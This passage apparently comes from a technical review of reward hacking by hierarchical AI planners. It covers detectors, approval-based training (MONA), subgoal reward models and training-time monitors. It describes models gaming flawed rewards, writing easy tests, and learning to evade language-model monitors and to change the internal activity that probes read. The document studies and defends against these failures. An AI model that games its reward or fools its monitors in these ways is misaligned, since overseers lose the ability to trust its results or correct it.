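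In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) propose a detector for this kind of system. A planner produces goal embeddings at several levels of detail, a coordinator routes them through narrow layers meant to be easier to interpret, and four executors combine them with the input text. Another component measures how well the executors agree. The detector labels a layer as a site of reward tampering or specification gaming if the layer's average activation and a separate detection score both exceed set thresholds. They then plot how these labels spread from planner to executors.

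They trained the system on 1,000 examples of human preferences between chatbot answers and tested it on 50 more. They report that dividing a task into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34 per cent, and that hacking was most frequent at about four to eight steps.

The reported results justify little confidence in the detector. The test groups for individual kinds of hacking contained at most about 25 examples. The published configuration lists divisions into 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and only one of these falls in the recommended range. The agreement score was .164 for every example in the test set, so one of the detector's measures of hacking risk, 1 minus that score, was always .836 and could not separate hacked answers from honest ones.

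The proxy and true rewards were correlated at −.283, which would fit a misleading proxy, but both rewards averaged almost exactly zero. Sahoo and Junkin do not report checking the detector's labels against known cases of hacking. They describe the link between the number of steps and hacking as a correlation, and acknowledge that the system's limited capacity might explain it. Although the title refers to embodied AI, the experiment used only text. The paper offers a design for looking inside a planner whose commands are vectors, but no evidence yet that the design can detect gaming.

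## Ways to prevent the gaming

To game its score, a planner needs an executor quirk, a blind spot in the reward model, and training that favours commands that use the quirk to exploit the blind spot. Engineers can try to remove any of these. They can also change what the planner is rewarded for, which determines whether exploiting a quirk raises its reward. In the drawer experiments, re-rendered images prevented most of the increase in wrong-object failures. The other evidence comes mainly from systems built to solve different problems.

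### Rewarding the outcome, the command or both

So far, the planner's reward has depended on the outcome of an execution. An evaluator could instead rate the command itself, before the executor acts. In the three-command example, A succeeds most often, while B is a rewording of A that triggers a quirk and produces false positives. A fourth command, F, would openly request the appearance of success, such as holding the lemon in front of the plate. If F produces false positives 90 per cent of the time and plain failures otherwise, its mean score is .645. The table compares four rewards for the planner.

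| Reward | A | B | F | Command favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score from the reward model | .455 | .635 | .645 | F |
| Approval of the wording (1 or 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B equally |
| Sum of the two | 1.455 | 1.635 | .645 | B |
| Approval based on the executor's real success rate | .50 | .20 | 0 | A |

Approval of the wording rules out F but cannot separate A from B, which ask for the same thing. Adding the outcome score ranks B above A, so rewarding both stops the planner from asking for failures but still teaches it to exploit the quirk. Only the last reward selects A, and it requires an evaluator who has watched what the executor does with each command and checked the real results.

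Yan and Lipton (2024) analyse a similar choice mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people can reliably judge only short stretches of behaviour. If a planner issues 10 commands and the executor takes 50 steps for each, people can judge 50 steps at a time but not all 500. In their example, the planner picks the arguments of an essay and the executor writes them out, so a person can grade one written argument, or the outline, but not the whole essay.

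When people give numerical ratings, feedback on the separate executions is enough. The ratings share a scale, so the planner's reward for a command can be the total rating of its execution. Yan and Lipton prove that an algorithm trained this way approaches the best possible result with the available subgoals, and that the executors' errors add up instead of multiplying.

Comparisons give less information. Comparing two attempts to put the lemon on the plate shows which attempt was better, but not whether the planner should have asked for something else first. Yan and Lipton prove that no number of such comparisons can guarantee a good planner, because none of them ranks one subgoal against another. People may also have to compare whole sequences of commands.

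A person who judges a planner's commands has to assume something about how the executor will carry them out. Yan and Lipton consider two kinds of feedback. With idealised feedback, the person imagines perfect execution, such as by judging an essay outline as if every argument in it were well written. With current feedback, the person judges the commands by what the executor can do now, which requires up-to-date knowledge of its abilities. Idealised feedback is easier to give, but it is biased and needs more data. Halving the part of the error that depends on feedback about executions takes sixteen times as many comparisons with idealised feedback and four times as many with current feedback.

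In this analysis, the bias fades because the executor keeps learning and approaches the ideal. A frozen executor does not improve, so someone who imagines perfect execution will keep approving B. Yan and Lipton report no experiments, and they do not say how people would keep track of the executor's current behaviour, though they suggest that AI assistance could help.

### A reward model for subgoals

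*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a planner on a reward model that scores only the planner's commands, which are subgoals such as positions for a robot arm to reach. People compare pairs of subgoals, and the reward model learns to predict their choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. It receives the current situation, the subgoal and the final goal, but nothing about what the executor then does.

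A misleading execution therefore cannot raise the score. The disadvantage is that people may prefer subgoals close to the final goal even when the executor cannot reach them yet. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r(s, g, G) - \alpha \max\big(d(g, x) - k,\; 0\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for subgoal *g* in situation *s*, and *G* is the final goal. The function *d* estimates how many steps separate the subgoal from the current position *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty applies only when this estimate exceeds the limit *k*, and α sets its size. The system regularly tests the executor on the planner's subgoals, raising *k* when the executor reaches most of them and lowering *k* when it often fails. When the executor fails to reach a subgoal, training also pushes that subgoal's estimated distance towards the maximum, so a point just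 behind a wall counts as far away.

The penalty adds some information about the executor to a reward that would otherwise depend only on the command. In six simulated tasks, *MENTOR* learned faster and more consistently than the methods it was compared with. A script supplied most of the preferences, so the results provide little evidence about the mistakes people would make. On a block-pushing task, *MENTOR* took 18.6 minutes to run the first thousand episodes, compared with 10.8 for a simpler method, but Zhou and colleagues report that *MENTOR* converged more than three times as fast.

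The distance limit would discourage commands that make an arm stop short, because the system measures whether the arm arrives. The limit would not detect an arm that arrives holding the wrong object. The planner could also learn to propose subgoals that the reward model overrates, which would be ordinary reward hacking that doesn't depend on executor quirks.

### Rewards that take the command into account

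Engineers can also give each level its own reward. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write such rewards as code from plain-English instructions. One reward scores the planner's choice of subtask, given the situation and the previous subtask. The other scores each of the executor's actions, given the current subtask. The researchers compared this pair with a single reward based only on the situation and the action, adding each to the existing rewards for completing the task.

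The single reward often lacked necessary information. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. Without the current subtask, the reward code could not easily determine that the robot was on its way to an egg. The code penalised the robot for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down the egg, and the robot did not learn to avoid the stool. In other cases, the code estimated which item the robot had last delivered from the robot's location.

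The next table covers only the rewards that led to a completed task. It shows how often the resulting policies earned the highest possible total score for the task and the instructions.

| Simulated task | Single reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Preparing a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people also watched videos of the policies for the rescue and salad tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the rescue policies an average overall rating of 4.64 with separate rewards and 3.46 with a single reward.

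None of these rewards was a learned reward model, and the experiments did not test for gaming. But they show what can go wrong when a reward has to infer the current command. A learned model that receives only the original task and the camera frames also has to infer the command, so it cannot easily check whether the executor followed it. A separate reward for the executor could also discourage quirks directly, but only if the executor is still being trained.

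*E3-Orch* freezes the executors and gives the orchestrator separate rewards for correct answers, low cost and complete plans. The completeness reward is 1 if a plan has every required field, assigns each step to an available executor, contains no circular dependencies and runs to a result, and 0 otherwise. This reward takes little compute and discourages broken plans, but it checks only their form. A plan that asks a subagent to "confirm that the tests pass" can earn a completeness reward of 1 even if the subagent never runs the tests.

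Liu and colleagues also rescale each of the three rewards before adding them together. When they added the raw rewards first, task performance fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points, probably because different combinations of rewards became harder to tell apart. Adding approval of commands to an outcome score could cause the same problem, with one signal outweighing the other.

### Approval before the outcome is known

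In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer gives this approval immediately, and training optimizes each step for its own reward, with no credit passed back from later steps. An early step that secretly prepares a reward hack therefore gains nothing from the hack's success, and is rewarded only if the overseer approved of it for other reasons.

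One experiment with *MONA* resembles the relation between a planner and an executor. A language model writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depends on whether the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With *MONA*, the overseer judged the tests before any program existed, and the model did not learn this strategy. In another experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning led an agent in a simple grid world to block a camera and then move more boxes than it should. *MONA* prevented this.

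The method's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan from its results if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan's value in advance. For a planner, that could rule out much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. In *VLA Grounder*, for example, the planner learned from its results that "white cylinder" worked better than "charger". An overseer unfamiliar with the VLA would have had little reason to prefer "white cylinder".

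The protection also depends on where each step ends. If a step includes both the command and its execution, and the reward model scores the result, B still earns more than A. To prevent this, the overseer has to approve the command before the executor acts, and the later score must not affect the planner.

Even then, approval does not remove a quirk the overseer does not know about. Suppose the overseer rejects C and approves A and B equally, so the planner chooses A and B half the time each. It will succeed in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent if it always chose B and 50 per cent if it always chose A. It will produce false positives in 40 per cent. Training no longer pushes the planner towards the quirk, but does not push it away. If the overseer finds the wording of B slightly clearer, enough training will still make the planner choose B.

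An overseer can correct this by watching the executor and withdrawing approval from B. The overseer must judge the executions by their real results, because approval based on the reward model's scores would bring back the same error. Outcomes then influence training again, but only through a person or system that has tried to find out why a command scored well.

### A stricter threshold for success

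If the planner still trains on outcomes, engineers can try to make the reward model harder to exploit. The simplest change is to raise the confidence threshold for labeling an attempt a success. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* while improving a VLA on five real-robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. They trained a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to, and used it to simulate many attempts. A reward model selected the successful ones, and the VLA trained on these along with successes from the real robot.

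The reward model was a fine-tuned vision-language model that received 16 frames and predicted whether the robot had completed the task. A person checked 40 of its predictions.

| Real result | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the 23 accepted attempts were failures, so about a third of the selected examples would have taught the VLA the wrong behavior. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this sharply reduced false positives. A stricter threshold usually rejects more real successes too, but that matters less when a world model can easily generate more attempts.

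After two rounds of the full method, the VLA's average success rate rose from 46.0 to 86.8 per cent. Training only on successes from the real robot raised it to 75.2 per cent. The experiments did not compare training with and without the stricter threshold, so its contribution to the gain is unknown. They also had no planner, and the VLA copied accepted attempts instead of searching for commands with high scores.

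A threshold helps when false positives score lower than real successes. In the three-command example, false positives score .70 and successes score .65, so a threshold of .68 would accept every false positive and reject every success. Robometer's published threshold had a similar fault on the drawer task. Before tightening a threshold, engineers need to examine the scores of the failures that the planner tends to produce.

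### Retraining on the planner's own attempts

Engineers can also label some of the planner's recent attempts and retrain the reward model on them. False positives from B may have been rare in the original data, but once the planner always issues B, a new sample of 50 attempts will contain about 35 such errors. Sampling recent attempts therefore makes the most important errors the easiest to collect, provided that someone can identify them.

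Guo and colleagues measured how much their world model improved when they fine-tuned it on the robot's own attempts as well as expert demonstrations. They replayed the recorded actions from 50 interactions with objects in the model, and checked whether it predicted the real results. Of the 20 interactions that had failed, the model predicted success for 11 after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, but for only one when the robot's attempts were included. Its correct predictions of success fell slightly, from 28 to 26 out of 30. The experiment tested a model that predicts videos, not a reward model that scores them, but both kinds of model are too optimistic when they have seen few failures.

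*MENTOR* applies the same principle to a reward model, updating the model's subgoal scores with new comparisons collected from recent episodes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues likewise got better robot policies after fine-tuning Robometer on recordings of failures.

Retraining can't help if the reward model's input looks the same for success and failure. Suppose a lemon in front of the plate looks exactly like a lemon on it, and the planner's option A appears to succeed in 60 per cent of attempts while option B appears to succeed in 90 per cent. New labels may teach the model to score all apparent successes lower, but B will still score higher than A on average as long as apparent successes score above plain failures.

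Engineers can solve this problem by also giving the reward model the command. It could then learn that an apparent success is real five times in six after command A, but only two times in nine after command B. If plain failures score zero, the mean rewards then match the true success rates, .50 for A and .20 for B. This works only for commands that appear in the labelled data. A planner that writes its own instructions might find a new phrase with the same effect as B, so engineers would have to keep collecting labels during training.

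Another camera angle, or evidence from outside the camera's view, may be more reliable than further labels. In software tasks, an evaluator can gather such evidence itself. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews training methods for agents that operate computers through the screen. It describes evaluators that run system commands to verify an agent's effects on the computer instead of only reading a record of its actions. Such an evaluator could run the tests that a subagent reports passing. These checks take extra time, and they miss any effect the evaluator doesn't look for.

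### Limits on optimisation

A strong KL penalty protects against commands that the starting planner almost never issues, but it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the planner starts by choosing A, B and C equally often, the penalty is β log 3 whether it moves to always choosing A or always choosing B. The planner then favors B over A because the reward model scores B higher.

The penalty also depends on how likely the starting planner was to write a command, not on what the command makes the executor do. Changing one common word may increase the penalty only slightly yet send a robot arm to a different object. A strong penalty limits both the damage and genuine improvement.

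Stopping training early has a similar effect, but engineers need a way to decide when to stop. The mean score keeps rising, so they have to label real outcomes at several stages. In the three-command example, the success rate falls from about 27 per cent at its peak to 20 per cent under the heaviest optimisation. For that difference to reach twice its standard error, engineers would need to label about 290 attempts at each stage. The share of false positives rises from 43 to 70 per cent over the same period, and detecting that change to the same standard would take only about 25 attempts at each stage. Counting failures that scored well can therefore give a much earlier warning than tracking success alone.

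Some harm may occur before the first check. In the drawer experiments, for example, wrong-object failures had already increased when training was a quarter complete. Luo and colleagues propose comparing scores before training, which can help, but only with failures that engineers already know about.

### Monitors during training

A monitor is a separate system that looks for reward hacking and changes the training when it finds some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies how well this works. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems, medical questions and short biographies, each with a known flaw in the reward. Some of their monitors were language models that read the answers. Others were probes, which are small classifiers that take the trained model's internal activity as input.

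Even with a KL penalty, every training run on the standard coding problems ended in reward hacking when there was no monitor. Lowering the reward whenever a monitor raised an alarm did not prevent reward hacking in most runs, and the models learned to produce answers that the monitor missed. When the monitor was a probe, they also learned to change the internal activity it was reading.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes in 10 or 30 per cent of cases did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. This is because a real monitor tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of answer, a pattern that a model can learn and that random mistakes lack. A planner's monitor that shares the reward model's blind spot could therefore be accurate overall and still miss nearly every false positive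 from B.

A second monitor may not be independent of the first. The accuracy of one language-model judge fell by 43 per cent after training against it. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. A second monitor therefore needs to use different evidence from the first, not just a different language model.

Strong penalties suppressed hacking better than weak ones, but they put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. When the monitor is a probe, Wong and colleagues recommend removing suspicious attempts from the training data instead of penalising them. This stopped models from changing their internal activity to avoid the probe, although some still found answers the probe missed.

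Removing suspicious attempts from the training data can lead a planner to favour a bad command. If a perfect monitor removed every false positive in the three-command example, two thirds of the remaining attempts with B would be successes, compared with five ninths of those with A. Training would still favour B, because removing the false positives hides B's main fault. If the system kept those attempts and gave them a score of zero, the mean reward would be .385 for A and .145 for B, and training would favour A. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk that zero scores teach the planner to evade the monitor against the risk that removal hides bad commands. A frozen executor reduces the first risk somewhat, since the planner can evade a monitor of behaviour only by finding another command.

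Easier tasks also reduced hacking. On an easier set of coding problems, 60 per cent of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the standard set. Honest attempts succeeded more often, so training reinforced them more. Easier tasks should also help with a planner whose false positives score lower than real successes. If honest commands already work fairly often, the average score is higher and a false positive is less likely to exceed it.

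Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes on the other two kinds of task. With a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging hacks, hacking in the biographies fell by 86 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. On the medical questions, it fell to about the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. Probes reduced hacking in the biographies by only 9 points. They conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. They tested one small model that did the tasks itself, on flaws they already knew about, so their results don't show whether a planner would respond to a monitor in the same way.

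### Repairing the executor

Fixing an executor's quirks prevents the planner from exploiting them. To find the quirks, engineers can test the executor without the planner, as Bista recommends. They should also score the same attempts with the reward model, because the most urgent quirks to fix are those that produce high scores but few real successes.

If a planner chooses from a short list of commands, engineers could test every command and allow only those that pass. For a planner that writes free text, they can test the commands it has come to prefer and a sample of similar ones. Restricting such a planner to approved wording would make it safer but would also prevent the improvements that Jeong and colleagues obtained by searching for better instructions.

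Once engineers have found a quirk, they can train the executor to follow the command more closely. Yan and Lipton's algorithm does this by giving the executor a large bonus for ending in the state that the command specified, in addition to its ratings for how it got there. The bonus is at least twice the highest total rating possible for a whole episode, so a policy that collects good ratings but misses its goal cannot outscore one that reaches it. The bonus requires a dependable test of whether the executor has reached the goal. If a learned model performs the test, training rewards the executor for reaching any state that the model mistakes for the goal.

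Training an executor on its own successes carries a similar risk. If a reward model selects the examples and a third of them are actually failures, as with the unadjusted verdicts in *VLAW*, the repair may teach the executor new quirks. The same reward model would probably overrate the results, because it accepted similar attempts as training data. People or independent sensors should therefore check the examples used for a repair, even if the planner's ordinary training relies on the reward model.

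Repairing the executor also changes the planner's decision problem. Suppose the repair makes the executor treat B exactly like A. Both commands then succeed half the time, and the planner's old preference for B is harmless. But if the repair also makes C produce false positives in 80 per cent of attempts and plain failures in the rest, C's mean score rises to .59, above the .455 that A and B each score. A planner that continues to train will move towards C, and its success rate will fall to zero.

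Repairing a VLA can give it a new quirk, as happened with Kurihara and Sunamoto's. Engineers therefore need to retest every command after a repair, including those that were harmless before. If they pause the planner's training during these tests, it cannot adapt to a new quirk before they have a chance to find it.
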